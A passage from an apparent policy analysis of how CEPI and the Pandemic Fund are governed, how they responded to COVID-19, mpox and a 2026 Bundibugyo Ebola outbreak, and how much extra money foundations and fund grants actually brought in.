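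Several rules limit any single donor's control of these funds. Independents outnumber investors on CEPI's board, and the Pandemic Fund's votes need support from both sides. Donors pay into a common pool, so a foundation cannot simply order the vaccine it prefers, and experts review proposals before money goes out. But these rules do not make anybody answerable to the people who need the vaccines. A patient in Sierra Leone has no more power to remove an independent expert who chooses her own successor than to remove a foundation's trustee.

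### CEPI's vote of December 2018

CEPI's decision to replace its detailed access policy with a short statement of principles is a good test of who decides, because both critics and defenders have described how the board made it. The original policy promised to publish a summary of the access terms in each contract unless the board approved an exception. A draft from October 2018 let exceptions be made without board approval. Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, opposed that draft at her last board meeting that month. The final text promised only summaries to help the board with its oversight.

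Seven voting members attended when the board adopted the final text in December. Under the current rules, seven is the quorum for a board of 12, and four votes would then be enough to pass a decision. Athersuch complained that the absent members included Peter Piot and Gagandeep Kang, who might have spoken up for developing countries.

Her complaint is weaker than it sounds. CEPI had sent the policy to every board member in November and asked for comments. Kang defended the policy afterwards, saying the board had discussed the documents extensively, and she thought people should trust CEPI's managers to negotiate good terms. Kang's absence therefore probably didn't change the result, though a bare quorum is still a poor way to decide such a contested policy.

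The pressure for the change had come from vaccine companies, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Gates or Wellcome pushed it through. So the independent majority may well have kept donors from dictating the policy, but it did not give affected countries much say. Liu's objections had depended on her holding a single seat, and she had left.

The rules also have a gap, because investors have to approve any single award of more than $100 million but not a policy that applies to every award. Under the 2026 terms of reference, CEPI's small committee can approve policies as well as awards, so a change like the one in 2018 might now need only three people present.

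MSF was also unhappy about how CEPI would fill Liu's seat. Rajeev Venkayya, who ran the drug company Takeda's vaccine business, chaired the committee drawing up the shortlist. CEPI replied that he worked with four other members, including Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation and Joachim Klein of Germany's research ministry. That answers the charge that industry alone was choosing, but it also shows that donors were helping to select the independent members who are supposed to limit donors' influence.

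The critics eventually made some gains. In May 2022, about three and a half years after Liu's departure, Githinji Gitahi, head of the African health charity Amref, joined the board. An outside review of CEPI's COVID-19 contracts, published that month, recommended adding a representative of civil society or a poorer country to the committee on access. Ravelo (2022), in *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*, reported that CEPI said its board and investors could see full contracts on request. CEPI said it could not publish the contracts because they contained its partners' confidential information. So it is mainly CEPI's own board and donors who can check its promises to poorer countries.

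### Two decisions at the Pandemic Fund

In May 2026 the Pandemic Fund's board held an extraordinary meeting about Ebola in Central and Eastern Africa and released up to $220.6 million in emergency grants. Its *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026), which reports the decision, is dated 29 May, 12 days after WHO declared an international emergency. The sum is about six times what the three foundations have promised the fund in total, so their money can hardly have determined the amount. The grants also show that donors were not withholding money from affected countries.

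But donors and recipients had no obvious reason to disagree in this case, because donors feared the spread of Ebola and recipients needed the money. The fund's statement also does not record who argued for what.

The decision to limit the fourth round of grants to 15 high-risk countries is a better test, because recipients' interests conflicted. Many governments on the recipient side must have given up their own chance of money in that round, and four votes from their side could have blocked the decision. They let it pass, which suggests that recipients on the board can look beyond their own applications, though this came only after three rounds of grants.

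The two cases suggest that donors do not simply overrule recipients at the Pandemic Fund, though donors can still decide how much money there is to share. A donor with a large unsigned pledge, as the United States had in June 2025, can influence the Fund without casting a vote. Gates and Wellcome have no comparable leverage over the Pandemic Fund, but they have it at CEPI because they provide a fifth of its core funding. Their leverage is greater while CEPI waits for new pledges for 2027–31.

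### Staff, expertise and parallel money

In December 2025 the Gates Foundation had no seat on CEPI's board, but its staff sat on the Scientific Advisory Committee. Kang, who by then worked for the foundation, chaired the Joint Coordination Group, which let her attend and speak at board meetings but not vote. In April 2026 Gates gained the foundation seat on the board, and Petra Khoury of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies became chair of the coordination group. Gates therefore had someone at board meetings both before and after the change.

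Such influence is hard to measure. If Kang persuaded the board of something, it could have been because she is a leading vaccine scientist or because her employer is one of CEPI's largest donors, and the minutes would not show which. CEPI would be foolish to exclude the foundations' experts, since few institutions employ as many people who understand vaccines for poor countries. The risk is that when the same small group advises on the science, helps to choose board members and provides part of the funding, few people will challenge a mistaken idea the group shares.

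The foundations also spend money alongside the funds. Owen's teams at the Gates Foundation work with partners to develop and distribute vaccines against diseases such as polio, HIV and malaria, and she manages Bill Gates's dealings with the heads of drug companies. A company negotiating with CEPI may also hope for a grant from the foundation, which gives it a reason to care what the foundation thinks even if nobody there raises the matter.

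The 100 Days Mission is the clearest example of the foundations' influence outside the boardroom. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, has its offices at Wellcome and receives money from both Wellcome and Gates. Both foundations also sit on its steering group, alongside governments, WHO and the drug makers' federation. The secretariat is separate from CEPI and its latest assessment was frank, but taking money from CEPI's two main private donors makes it a less independent check on the mission. The secretariat expects to finish its work by the end of 2026.

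## How did the two funds perform when epidemics came?

CEPI announced its first three COVID-19 vaccine projects 12 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In May 2026, the Pandemic Fund approved money for an Ebola epidemic 12 days after WHO declared an international emergency. But what this speed achieved depended mostly on what others had prepared or controlled. In 2021, rich governments secured COVID-19 vaccines ahead of the sharing scheme that CEPI helped to run. When Ebola broke out in 2026, nobody had begun human trials of a vaccine against the species of virus that caused it.

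### CEPI's first COVID-19 projects

The three projects belonged to Inovio, the University of Queensland and the American company Moderna. CEPI already had contracts with Inovio and Queensland for earlier work, which helps explain how it moved so fast. Only Moderna's vaccine came into wide use. Queensland abandoned its candidate that December because it caused false positives on HIV tests. CEPI paid for Moderna's first trial doses, but the US government paid for most of what followed, so CEPI deserves little credit for that vaccine's success.

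CEPI later built a much larger portfolio with about $1.3 billion from donors. According to Halabi and colleagues, it supported vaccine developers as well as suppliers such as Dynavax, which made an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, and Stevanato, which made glass vials. The United States took stakes in six vaccine candidates, and by March 2021 it had contracts for more than a billion doses, all for its own population.

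CEPI benefited in 2020 from an agreement it had signed with WHO in 2017 on how the two would work together in an emergency. Halabi and colleagues credit such agreements with a fairly clear division of labour that year. Gavi financed vaccine purchases, WHO and UNICEF helped countries prepare to receive the vaccines, and CEPI supported their development. CEPI also ended up handling many of the talks with regulators and manufacturers.

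### Why COVAX fell short

Together these organisations ran COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme. Rich governments would buy doses through it with their own money, while 92 poorer countries would get subsidised doses. The poorer countries also had to commit some money in advance, plan how to distribute the vaccines, and promise to cover manufacturers' losses from legal claims.

COVAX offered rich governments a form of insurance. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, and a buyer with a share in CEPI's whole portfolio was less likely to end up with nothing. But a government that could afford its own portfolio had little use for this insurance. If each candidate had a 40% chance of success, independent of the others, a government with contracts for six would have a 95% chance of at least one working vaccine. A direct contract also gave it an earlier place in the queue. Few rich governments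 bought through COVAX, although many gave it money.

Rich governments' direct purchases hurt COVAX because factories could not make enough doses for everyone in 2021. Suppose a factory makes 100 million doses a month. Rich governments order 600 million, and some months later, once COVAX has the cash, it orders 300 million. If the factory fills orders in sequence, COVAX gets its first dose in the seventh month of production. If they had all ordered together and shared the output in proportion to their orders, COVAX would have received 33 million doses in the first month. So a government that donated to COVAX but ordered ahead of it delayed the doses its donation paid for.

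COVAX raised money slowly, taking 15 months to reach $10 billion, according to a discussion at the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington research institute. CGD's *Getting the World Bank's New At-Risk Financing Plans Across the Finish Line* cites an estimate by the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Tristan Reed that late purchase agreements account for 60–75% of the delay in deliveries to low- and middle-income countries.

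The estimate probably somewhat overstates how much money mattered. A poor country that signed early might still have had to wait if a manufacturer preferred a bigger customer or a government kept the doses at home. In spring 2021, for example, India held back exports from the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main supplier, and COVAX did not receive the doses it had contracted for.

COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It had shipped about 1.1 billion, or 55% of the target, by 15 January 2022, and 1.72 billion by September 2022. The late doses also did less good, because many people had already caught the virus.

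Halabi and colleagues report that nearly 85% of the doses given worldwide went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries. This figure overstates what rich governments took from COVAX, because upper-middle-income countries include China, which vaccinated its huge population with vaccines it made itself.

### What COVAX achieved

The best argument for COVAX is the number of lives saved by its main vaccine, Oxford–AstraZeneca, which Halabi and colleagues estimate at 6 million in the vaccine's first year. COVAX was not responsible for all of them, because Britain, India and many other countries used the vaccine without going through COVAX. CEPI doesn't deserve all the credit either, because the British government also paid for the vaccine's development.

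Even a small share of those lives would still be a good return. If COVAX was responsible for a tenth of them, it saved 600,000 people in a year. Counting the whole $10 billion, each life cost about $17,000 to save, which a rich country's health service would consider cheap. The true share could be smaller, because some countries would have found doses elsewhere, or larger, because the 6 million leaves out COVAX's other vaccines.

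COVAX therefore did much better as a subsidy for countries with no other supplier than as a replacement for governments buying their own vaccines. CEPI could do little about this because its contracts gave it some rights over the vaccines it had funded, but no power over governments that wanted to vaccinate their own voters first.

### Mpox in 2024

WHO declared mpox, a viral disease that causes fever and a painful rash, an international emergency in August 2024. The following month, the Pandemic Fund fast-tracked $129 million to affected countries. In its June 2026 factsheet, the Pandemic Fund (2026) cites its support during the mpox and Ebola outbreaks as evidence that it is agile.

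The mpox decision was quick partly because the fund could choose from applications to its second call for proposals, which had closed in May. The fund announced the rest of that round in October, so fast-tracking brought the decision forward by only about a month.

In its first funding round, the Pandemic Fund took about half a year to get from a decision to a payment. At that pace the mpox money would have reached the implementing entities around March 2025, seven months into the emergency. Money that arrives then is still useful for laboratories and training, which countries need after an outbreak as well as during it, but it is too late for tracing the first contacts.

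WHO's quickest fund is a contingency fund for those first days. It paid out $55.5 million for all emergencies in 2024 and took in only $22 million, according to The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025). The Pandemic Fund could offer more than twice that payout for a single disease, but not nearly as fast.

CEPI had less to do in the 2024 mpox epidemic than in 2020, because a licensed vaccine already existed. It supported studies of that vaccine in groups for which there was too little evidence, such as children and pregnant women. The bigger problem was getting enough doses to affected countries. Neither fund normally buys vaccines for general use, so neither could do much about the shortage.

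### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola on 15 May 2026, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. The last Bundibugyo outbreak, in 2012, had 59 cases and lasted about three months, according to allAfrica's *What Is the Bundibugyo Virus Disease?* (2026). The 2026 outbreak went differently, as the table shows.

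| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | – | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 22 May | – | The UN releases $60 million from its central emergency fund |
| 29 May | – | The Pandemic Fund approves up to $220.6 million |
| 1 June | – | CEPI announces support for three vaccine candidates |
| Late July | over 2,500 | The first volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine |
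| 13 September | over 7,200 | – |
| 23 September | over 7,800 | Donors announce about $2.9 billion in New York |
| 20 October | 9,704 | A vaccine trial is under way; Kenya and Nigeria have imported cases |
| 29–30 November | 12,366 | The first people in the trial receive Oxford's vaccine |

WHO's latest count, reported in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026), includes 6,082 deaths. Congo's health ministry has a slightly lower count. Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 killed more people.

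*WHO says Ebola outbreak in Congo tops 2,400 cases, nearly 1,000 deaths* (Dönmez, 2026) reported 2,423 cases as of 21 July, and *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (CEPI, 2026) reported over 7,200 as of 13 September. These counts imply almost 90 new cases a day between the two dates. Since then the average has been about 67 a day. The epidemic has stopped accelerating but is not clearly shrinking, and these figures include only laboratory-confirmed cases.

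### How far the vaccines have come

When CEPI (2026) chose its three candidates on 1 June, no Bundibugyo vaccine was in clinical development. CEPI's first commitments came to about $62 million, according to ASCP's *CEPI To Donate Around $60M To Moderna, Others To Develop Ebola Bundibugyo* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

| Developer | CEPI's first commitment | Position on 1 December 2026 |
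|---|---|---|
| Moderna | up to $50 million | Doses in Congo, about to join the trial there |
| University of Oxford and Serum Institute | up to $8.6 million | In the trial since 30 November |
| IAVI | $3.2 million to start with | Not yet in the trial |

In June, IAVI (2026) announced that WHO considered its vaccine candidate the most promising, but Oxford's and Moderna's have since overtaken it. Oxford's reached the trial first, with about a sixth of the money that CEPI had offered Moderna. Neither WHO's ranking nor the size of the award predicted which candidate would be ready first, which is another good argument for backing several. By September, CEPI was supporting five candidates.

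Oxford's team took only eight weeks to get from concept to first human trial, one of its scientists said in Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. The team could move this quickly because it reused the harmless carrier virus from the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine and changed the part that trains the immune system to recognise Ebola. The Serum Institute made about 620,000 doses within two weeks, before anyone had received one, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026).

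The Tumaini trial in Congo tests several vaccines on contacts of people with confirmed infections, an approach called ring vaccination. The first participant received Oxford's vaccine on 30 November, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026), a joint statement by the trial's partners. That was 199 days after Congo declared the outbreak, about twice as long as the 100 Days Mission allows for a finished vaccine. But comparable trials took a year to start in 2014, even though about 15 Ebola vaccines were already in development.

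A vaccine that was ready in May might not have saved all of those 199 days. The Tumaini trial began in October with Ervebo, which is licensed against the more common Ebola virus and may give some protection against Bundibugyo. Ervebo had passed its safety tests years before but still took about five months to enter the trial. Doubts about whether it would work probably caused some of the delay, and researchers also had to design the trial, get it approved and set it up in a war zone. Congo was confirming dozens of cases a day in November, when the trial had four rings in place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Candidate vaccine by SII, Oxford varsity to join Ebola trial*.

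CEPI's Bundibugyo programme funds Tumaini. The programme's money comes from the European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea, Italy, a private foundation called the Fund for Science and Technology, and CEPI's own core funding. Gates and Wellcome are not named as donors to the programme, so they contributed through the core funding they had already given. CEPI could commit money within weeks of the outbreak partly because it could draw on this core funding.

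Access to the vaccines is less settled. Moderna has promised at least 500,000 doses for low- and middle-income countries if regulators license its vaccine. Think Global Health's *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo is the UN Pandemic Meeting's* (2026) points out that nobody has said how many would go to Congo, which shared the virus samples that developers needed. MSF told AP that it wants prices to reflect the cost of manufacture plus a reasonable margin (*First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola*, 2026).

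### What was in the Pandemic Fund's package

The Pandemic Fund's $220.6 million contained less new help than the total suggests. The Pandemic Fund (2026) described two parts:

- Up to $175.7 million, or 80%, was money that nine countries could redirect from projects it was already funding. The nine included Congo, Rwanda and South Sudan, but also Angola and Zambia, which were only at risk.
- Up to $44.9 million was for projects still in preparation in Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo, which the fund would approve faster than usual.

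Countries had to ask for the money, so the total is an upper limit. Redirecting it was sensible, since a laboratory that Congo planned for next year can't help patients this year. But redirecting the money leaves the country with less for the laboratory. The fund could redirect so much partly because its projects had been slow to spend their grants.

At its maximum, the package would equal almost half of the $465 million six-month response plan that Africa CDC (2026), the African Union's public health agency, drew up with WHO. No other early sum was as big as this late-May offer, though the UN had released its $60 million a week earlier.

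The effect of the fund's earlier grants on Congo is harder to judge. Of the 482 deaths Congo added to its count in roughly the two weeks before 20 October, 307 occurred outside treatment centres, according to WHO's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). So five months into the epidemic, health workers were still finding many patients too late or not at all. Better surveillance is supposed to prevent this, but armed groups and angry crowds have attacked clinics and driven health teams out, and laboratory equipment cannot stop them.

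Earlier investment did help in some places. The main laboratory testing for Ebola in eastern Congo and the emergency centre in Kinshasa began under an older World Bank programme, according to the World Bank's *Response to Ebola Outbreak in Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Uganda*. Uganda had 20 cases and ended its outbreak in July. Its foreign minister partly credited a health system that was ready to respond.

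Uganda was not one of the nine countries with active projects to redirect, so the Pandemic Fund probably had little to do with this success. Uganda also had no war in the affected area. The comparison is therefore encouraging for preparedness in general but offers little evidence about the fund. Nigeria's first patient in October had come from Uganda, so the virus may not have disappeared there for good.

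### The $2.9 billion that came in September

Four months after the outbreak began, the United States called a meeting of foreign ministers in New York. Africa CDC (2026) put the commitments at about $2.9 billion in cash and in kind, including $886 million from the United States, €500 million from the EU and $433 million from the World Bank. It also listed the Pandemic Fund as a major contributor, so the Fund's package is probably part of the total.

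The Pandemic Fund's package is less than 8% of that sum, and CEPI's first commitments to the vaccines are about 2%. Donors have promised the Pandemic Fund nearly $3 billion in total since 2022. These donors and others announced almost the same amount for one epidemic in connection with a single meeting.

On 2 November, 40 days after the September meeting, the head of Africa CDC, Jean Kaseya, said that two-thirds of the pledged money was still outstanding, according to Yeni Şafak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed*. That leaves about $1.9 billion unpaid. Congo had confirmed well over 2,000 more cases since the meeting.

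The $2.9 billion is over six times the size of the late May plan, though some of it is for neighbouring countries and longer-term work, so not all of it is the cost of having acted late. Governments have been far more willing to pay for an epidemic they can see than to pay the same amount beforehand, when it might have kept the epidemic small.

### Day Zero financing

One proposed remedy is to arrange the money in advance. *What Is Day Zero Financing?* (Agarwal, 2024) describes a system that would make funds available as soon as a pandemic threat appears. The World Bank has drafted a version, the Day Zero Financing Framework, that would let countries use Bank loans to buy vaccines, tests and treatments before regulators have approved them. CGD notes that the Bank's rules at first prohibited this during COVID-19, while rich countries were placing their orders.

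Buying early is a gamble, but often a good one. Let p be the chance that a vaccine succeeds, C the cost of the doses, and B the benefit of having them sooner. If the vaccine works, the buyer would have paid for the doses anyway, so it wastes money only if the vaccine fails. Buying early is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If the 620,000 doses that the Serum Institute made before the first trial cost $10 each and had a one in three chance of working, then C is $6.2 million and B has to exceed $12.4 million. The response plan of late May cost about $78 million a month, so a vaccine that shortened the epidemic by five days would save about $13 million, which is enough even without counting the lives saved.

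The Bank could also buy vaccines itself, before any country has ordered them. The poorest countries would get doses sooner, but the Bank would lose money if the vaccine failed or nobody wanted it. CGD suggests capping that risk. It estimates that $1.5 billion, about the income that the Bank's main lending arm can allocate in a year, would on average yield enough successful doses for 38 million people. That would cover the key health workers in all the countries that borrow from the Bank.

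Newsroom America's *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI and Backs World Bank* (2026) reports that Britain endorsed the framework at the UN in September. CGD had hoped for approval before the Bank's annual meetings in Bangkok in October. The Bank's shareholders have some reason to hesitate, since a country that borrows for a vaccine that fails still has to repay the loan. CGD also warns that countries may hold back if they would lose free doses later by buying early, so it wants early buyers to get priority and keep their claim to subsidised supplies.

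Gavi already has a facility of this kind. It includes a $500 million First Response Fund and, according to Gavi's *How day zero financing could help protect the world during the next*, a further €1 billion that Gavi can draw early against donors' grants. In the Ebola epidemic, Gavi has used the First Response Fund to reserve up to 1.5 million doses of Oxford's vaccine, and it has offered up to $40 million to get factories ready. CEPI pays for the research, while Gavi promises to buy the vaccine. Gavi could make that promise before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked because it had the money in hand.

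Day Zero money would have helped COVAX more than it could have helped Congo. COVAX had vaccines to order but too little cash to order them early. Earlier orders would have sped up the total supply only if they led manufacturers to build more capacity. Otherwise they would just have changed who waited. In Congo, no loan could have bought a Bundibugyo vaccine in May, because there was none to buy.

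Somebody would have had to develop a vaccine in advance, and that may not have been a good use of CEPI's limited money. Taking a single candidate through its early trials costs around $50 million if nothing goes wrong. A working vaccine that cut the $2.9 billion bill by a tenth would save $290 million. The investment would therefore have paid off financially if the chance of such an epidemic was above about one in six, or above about one in two if the candidate had only a one in three chance of working. Few people would have put the chance that high for a virus whose last outbreak had infected 59 people.

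A vaccine is much easier to justify when the benefit is counted in lives, since a tenth of the deaths so far is about 600 people. But the same argument applies to every other rare virus, and CEPI cannot afford a finished vaccine for each. Methods that work for many viruses look like a better use of the money, because they help whichever virus appears. Paying in advance for trial plans and research teams also seems worthwhile. They cost much less than a vaccine, and without them the testing of Ervebo had to wait until October, even though it was already licensed.

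## How much extra money did the foundations and the funds bring in?

Governments have given CEPI about $6.20 for every dollar from private donors, and the Pandemic Fund reports that its grants have brought in more than seven times their value. Neither figure measures how much of that money would have been given without the foundations or the fund. The foundations probably had some effect on government contributions to CEPI and very little on those to the Pandemic Fund. The Pandemic Fund's grants have probably attracted some new money, but much less than the $10.1 billion it reports.

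### Why a ratio doesn't measure additionality

Additionality is the part of a sum of money that would not have come about without the funder in question:

additional money = what others gave − what they would have given without the funder

A leverage ratio divides other people's money by the funder's own, without subtracting what the others would have given anyway. Suppose foundations give $100 million to a fund and governments give $600 million. The ratio is six whatever the governments would have given without the foundations, but the extra money raised depends on that amount. If the governments would have given $500 million, the foundations brought in $100 million, or one dollar for each of their own. If the governments would have given $600 million, the foundations brought in nothing. If the governments would have given $650 million because nobody else was paying, the foundations displaced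 $50 million of government money.

The third case is a real possibility for a fund like CEPI, because vaccine knowledge is a public good and a government has less reason to pay for it when someone else is paying.

A ratio can also rise because some donors give less. If the foundations had given half as much and governments the same, the ratio would have doubled. Every donor can also claim to have leveraged all the others' money. If all n donors to a fund that raised T did this, their claims would add up to (n − 1) × T. CEPI has more than 30 donors, so their claims would add up to at least 30 times what it received.

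### What the CEPI ratios reflect

CEPI's ratio of government to private money varies widely with the purpose of the money. For core funding, governments gave $3.20 for each private dollar in 2017–21 and $4.30 in 2022–26. For COVID-19 vaccines, they gave $26 for each private dollar in 2017–21.

The ratio for COVID-19 was eight times the ratio for Lassa and Nipah, and the pandemic is a much more likely explanation than the foundations' influence. Governments were closing their borders and wanted a vaccine for their own citizens. They cut their COVID-19 giving to CEPI by about 70% in the next period, when the emergency had passed.

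A government, Norway's, also did most of the fundraising. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway mobilises international support for vaccine development effort* (2020) describes how the prime minister, Erna Solberg, began looking for donors in January 2020 after meeting CEPI's chief executive. She contacted Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, among others, while her ministers called their counterparts. By 18 March, Germany had promised €140 million, and Finland, Denmark and Sweden had also pledged money. Nine days later, Norway promised CEPI another 2.2 billion kroner, on top of the 1.6 billion it had already announced, according to the ministry's *Norway to increase support for vaccine development by NOK 2.2 billion* (2020). A ministry can be expected to credit its own ministers in a press release, but the speed of the pledges fits its account.

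The foundations can claim some indirect credit because they helped to build CEPI, which could take the money in early 2020 because it already had staff, contracts and a bank account. Without CEPI, though, many of these governments would probably have spent the money on vaccines in another way, as the United States did on a much larger scale.

Excluding the COVID-19 money, governments gave $3.90 for each private dollar over the two periods. This ratio describes the partnership more fairly, but it still includes all the money governments would have given anyway.

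### What the Pandemic Fund's $11.5 billion contains

The Pandemic Fund's board published a factsheet in March 2026 that put the amount "mobilized" at $11.5 billion. The Fund breaks this total down into $1.4 billion in grants, $4.0 billion in co-investment from recipient countries and $6.1 billion in co-financing from international partners. The total therefore includes the grants themselves as well as the money they are supposed to have brought in. The remaining $10.1 billion is 7.2 times the grants, which matches the ratio of "over 1:7" that the Pandemic Fund (2026) gives in its second progress report.

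The $10.1 billion started out as promises in grant applications. Each applicant lists what its government and its partners will spend on the same project. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Guidance Note For Applicants of the Fourth Call to Proposals* (2026), a letter of intent is enough evidence of this planned spending. Applicants can include staff time, equipment, land and buildings, which they convert into dollars.

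The guidance note requires "new, additional funding", but existing money qualifies if the government redirects it to the project. Suppose a health ministry moves $5 million from hospital repairs to a laboratory that the fund supports. The fund can then record $5 million of co-investment, although the government is spending no more than before.

The rules for the first round were looser. Mei, Onarheim and colleagues (2023), a working group nominated by the board, wrote *Guiding Principles on Co-financing, Co-investment, and Country Ownership*, which the fund attached to its first call for proposals. They wanted projects to attract new resources "over time" and warned against double counting. But they also suggested higher scores for proposals that used existing money from development banks, and they let policy commitments count as co-investment. Applicants therefore had good reason to include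 loans that were already under way.

Applicants still have this incentive. The Pandemic Fund's *Scoring and Weighting Methodology* (2025) for the third round lists co-financing and co-investment as one of the five areas that the expert panel assesses. A larger co-financing figure can help a country win a grant, and its partners lose nothing by signing a letter about money they had planned to spend anyway.

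The Pandemic Fund acknowledges in a footnote to its first progress report that its figures assume partners and countries will keep their promises. *Strengthening Our Defenses Against Global Health Threats* (Basu, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, projects from the first two rounds had received 45% of the promised co-financing and 21.5% of the promised co-investment.

Basu, who heads the fund's secretariat, takes this as a sign of strong early momentum, and it does show that much of the money is real. It is less encouraging as evidence that the fund's grants brought in extra money. By the same date, the fund had sent out only 27% of its own money for projects, so partners were spending faster than the grants that supposedly attracted them. Their projects may well have been running already. This is only a hint, because development banks can also be quicker to spend.

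Basu adds that most of the co-financing comes from development banks, which mainly lend. When a country repays a loan, its own taxpayers have covered most of the cost, so part of the "international" $6.1 billion should be counted with the countries' $4.0 billion.

### One project in Cambodia

The average also hides enormous differences between projects. The table uses figures from the Pandemic Fund's appeal to donors, in millions of US dollars.

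| First-round project | Grant | Co-financing | Co-investment | Other money per grant dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 19.5 | 395.2 | 3.2 | 20.5 |
| Yemen | 26.0 | 81.6 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Ethiopia | 50.0 | 63.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Caribbean | 16.0 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| All 19 projects | 338 | 1,616 | 404 | 6.0 |

Cambodia's partners, which include the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, account for about a quarter of the whole round's co-financing. Without Cambodia, the round's ratio falls from 6.0 to 5.1. A grant of $19.5 million probably did not cause two development banks and a UN agency to provide $395 million. More probably, the grant joined a large programme that the banks were planning or already running. Such a grant can be sensible, since it may add laboratories to a programme that would otherwise have built only clinics, but it brings in little extra money.

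The appeal lists the same co-investment, $3,249,347, for both Cambodia and Ethiopia, so at least one of the two figures is probably a copying error.

The amount a project attracts also depends heavily on the country's income. In the first round, projects in low-income countries attracted $1.50 for each grant dollar, while all the others attracted $8.70. A fund that tried to maximise this ratio would therefore avoid the poorest countries, even though a weakest-link good requires investing in them. The fund's fourth round rightly goes to 15 high-risk countries, and the guidance note exempts those in or near debt distress from the co-investment target. The ratio will probably fall as a result, and the fund should not be blamed for that.

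This does affect the fund's plans, which rely on $4.80 from international partners for every dollar in grants. In low-income countries, the first round attracted $1.40 from these partners per grant dollar.

No one knows what share of the $10.1 billion is additional. If a tenth is, each dollar in grants brought in about 70 cents; if a quarter is, $1.80; and if half is, $3.60. A share near 100% is implausible, because the first round's principles rewarded existing money. Even 70 cents would be a respectable result, since the grant itself also pays for something useful.

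### Did the foundations draw governments into CEPI?

The case for the foundations is that they committed to CEPI first, and governments followed because the foundations' money and reputation made it a safe choice.

The order of commitments in 2017 doesn't support this, because CEPI (2017) announced the money from Norway, Japan, Germany, Gates and Wellcome on the same day. That July, Norway added $70 million to its original investment, as CEPI (2017) reported. By the time COVID-19 arrived, it was providing $200 million, according to CEPI, twice what either foundation had promised at the launch. Norway's public health institute also hosted CEPI in its first few years, providing office space and administrative help.

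The foundations' presence was not enough to bring in every government. According to the launch announcement, India, a co-founder, was "finalizing the level of a significant funding commitment", but more than nine years later it was still not on CEPI's list of donors.

Participants disagree about where the idea for CEPI came from, and each points to its own role. The Norwegian foreign ministry wrote in 2020 that the idea "was conceived in Norway". The World Economic Forum traces it to Davos, where the Forum holds its meetings. The accounts agree more on why governments paid. In the Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister's *Norway intensifies efforts to fight global disease outbreaks* (2017), Solberg gave the Ebola epidemic as the reason for Norway's funding increase. CEPI described itself at its launch as a response to four expert reports on Ebola.

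The 2022 pledges are better evidence that the foundations brought in extra money, because the foundations pledged before any government did. But CEPI was asking all its donors for money at the time, and most of them would have pledged within a few months of one another anyway, so the order of the pledges doesn't show that the foundations persuaded governments to give.

In 2026 governments pledged before the foundations did, and the United Kingdom, Norway and Singapore promised a quarter less than in 2022. The drop may be due to the lack of an example from the foundations, but it may also be due to governments cutting aid.

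If Norway and Japan would have given without the foundations, a rough upper limit on the foundations' effect in the early years is $1.90 of extra government money for each private dollar. Those two governments promised about $245 million at the launch for the first five years. Subtracting that leaves $356 million of government core funding for 2017–21, and the limit assumes that none of this would have been given without the foundations. The true figure is probably well below a dollar. It could exceed $1.90 only if Norway or Japan also gave partly because the foundations did, and Norway's conduct makes that doubtful for Norway.

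The Pandemic Fund shows that governments can set up a joint fund with hardly any foundation money. Italy and Indonesia promoted it while they chaired the G20, with strong support from the United States. By the World Bank's accounts, foundations had paid only $36 million by June 2025. So small a sum is very unlikely to have persuaded the United States to pay $700 million. The fund's ratio of $47 from governments for each foundation dollar therefore doesn't show how much government money the foundations brought in.

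The Pandemic Fund followed a pandemic that had hurt every donor, whereas CEPI followed an epidemic that had mostly spared them. Governments may need more persuading in CEPI's situation. The Pandemic Fund is therefore good evidence that foundation money isn't always necessary, but only modest evidence that CEPI could have managed without it.

### Did governments move the money from somewhere else?

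Even money that is new to CEPI may have been moved from other global health spending. The *Pandemic Fund Tracker*, which lists donors' pledges, defines additionality much more strictly, as money beyond existing spending on global health and development.

Some governments can hardly contribute extra money. Norway has long aimed to spend about 1% of its national income on aid. If a contribution to CEPI counts towards that target, other aid has to shrink by the same amount unless the government exceeds the target. The EU pays from Horizon Europe, whose budget is fixed for seven years, so each euro for CEPI normally leaves one euro less for other research.

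Norway's emergency contributions show how hard it is to tell whether money was extra. The foreign ministry stressed that the 36 million kroner it gave in January 2020 came on top of its ordinary contributions to CEPI. The money was therefore not relabelled CEPI funding, but Norway could still have cut other aid to pay for it. The ministry called the later 2.2 billion kroner "research funding", which could describe either the budget it came from or its purpose. CEPI draws on several kinds of government budget, any of which could have grown to cover the contributions or stayed the same.

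For the Pandemic Fund, displacement can occur twice, once when donors pay in and again when countries and partners add their share. If d is the share of the grants that donors would otherwise have spent on preparedness, and a is the additional share of the other money, then the extra spending on preparedness is

(1 − d) × $1.4 billion + a × $10.1 billion

If d is 0.5 and a is 0.1, this comes to $1.7 billion, or 15% of $11.5 billion. The values for d and a are guesses, but neither is especially pessimistic.

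Displacement can be useful even though total spending is unchanged, as when a government moves money from a poor project to a good vaccine. It is a loss when the money comes from something better, such as routine childhood vaccination, and a tighter aid budget makes that more likely.

### What the foundations add besides money

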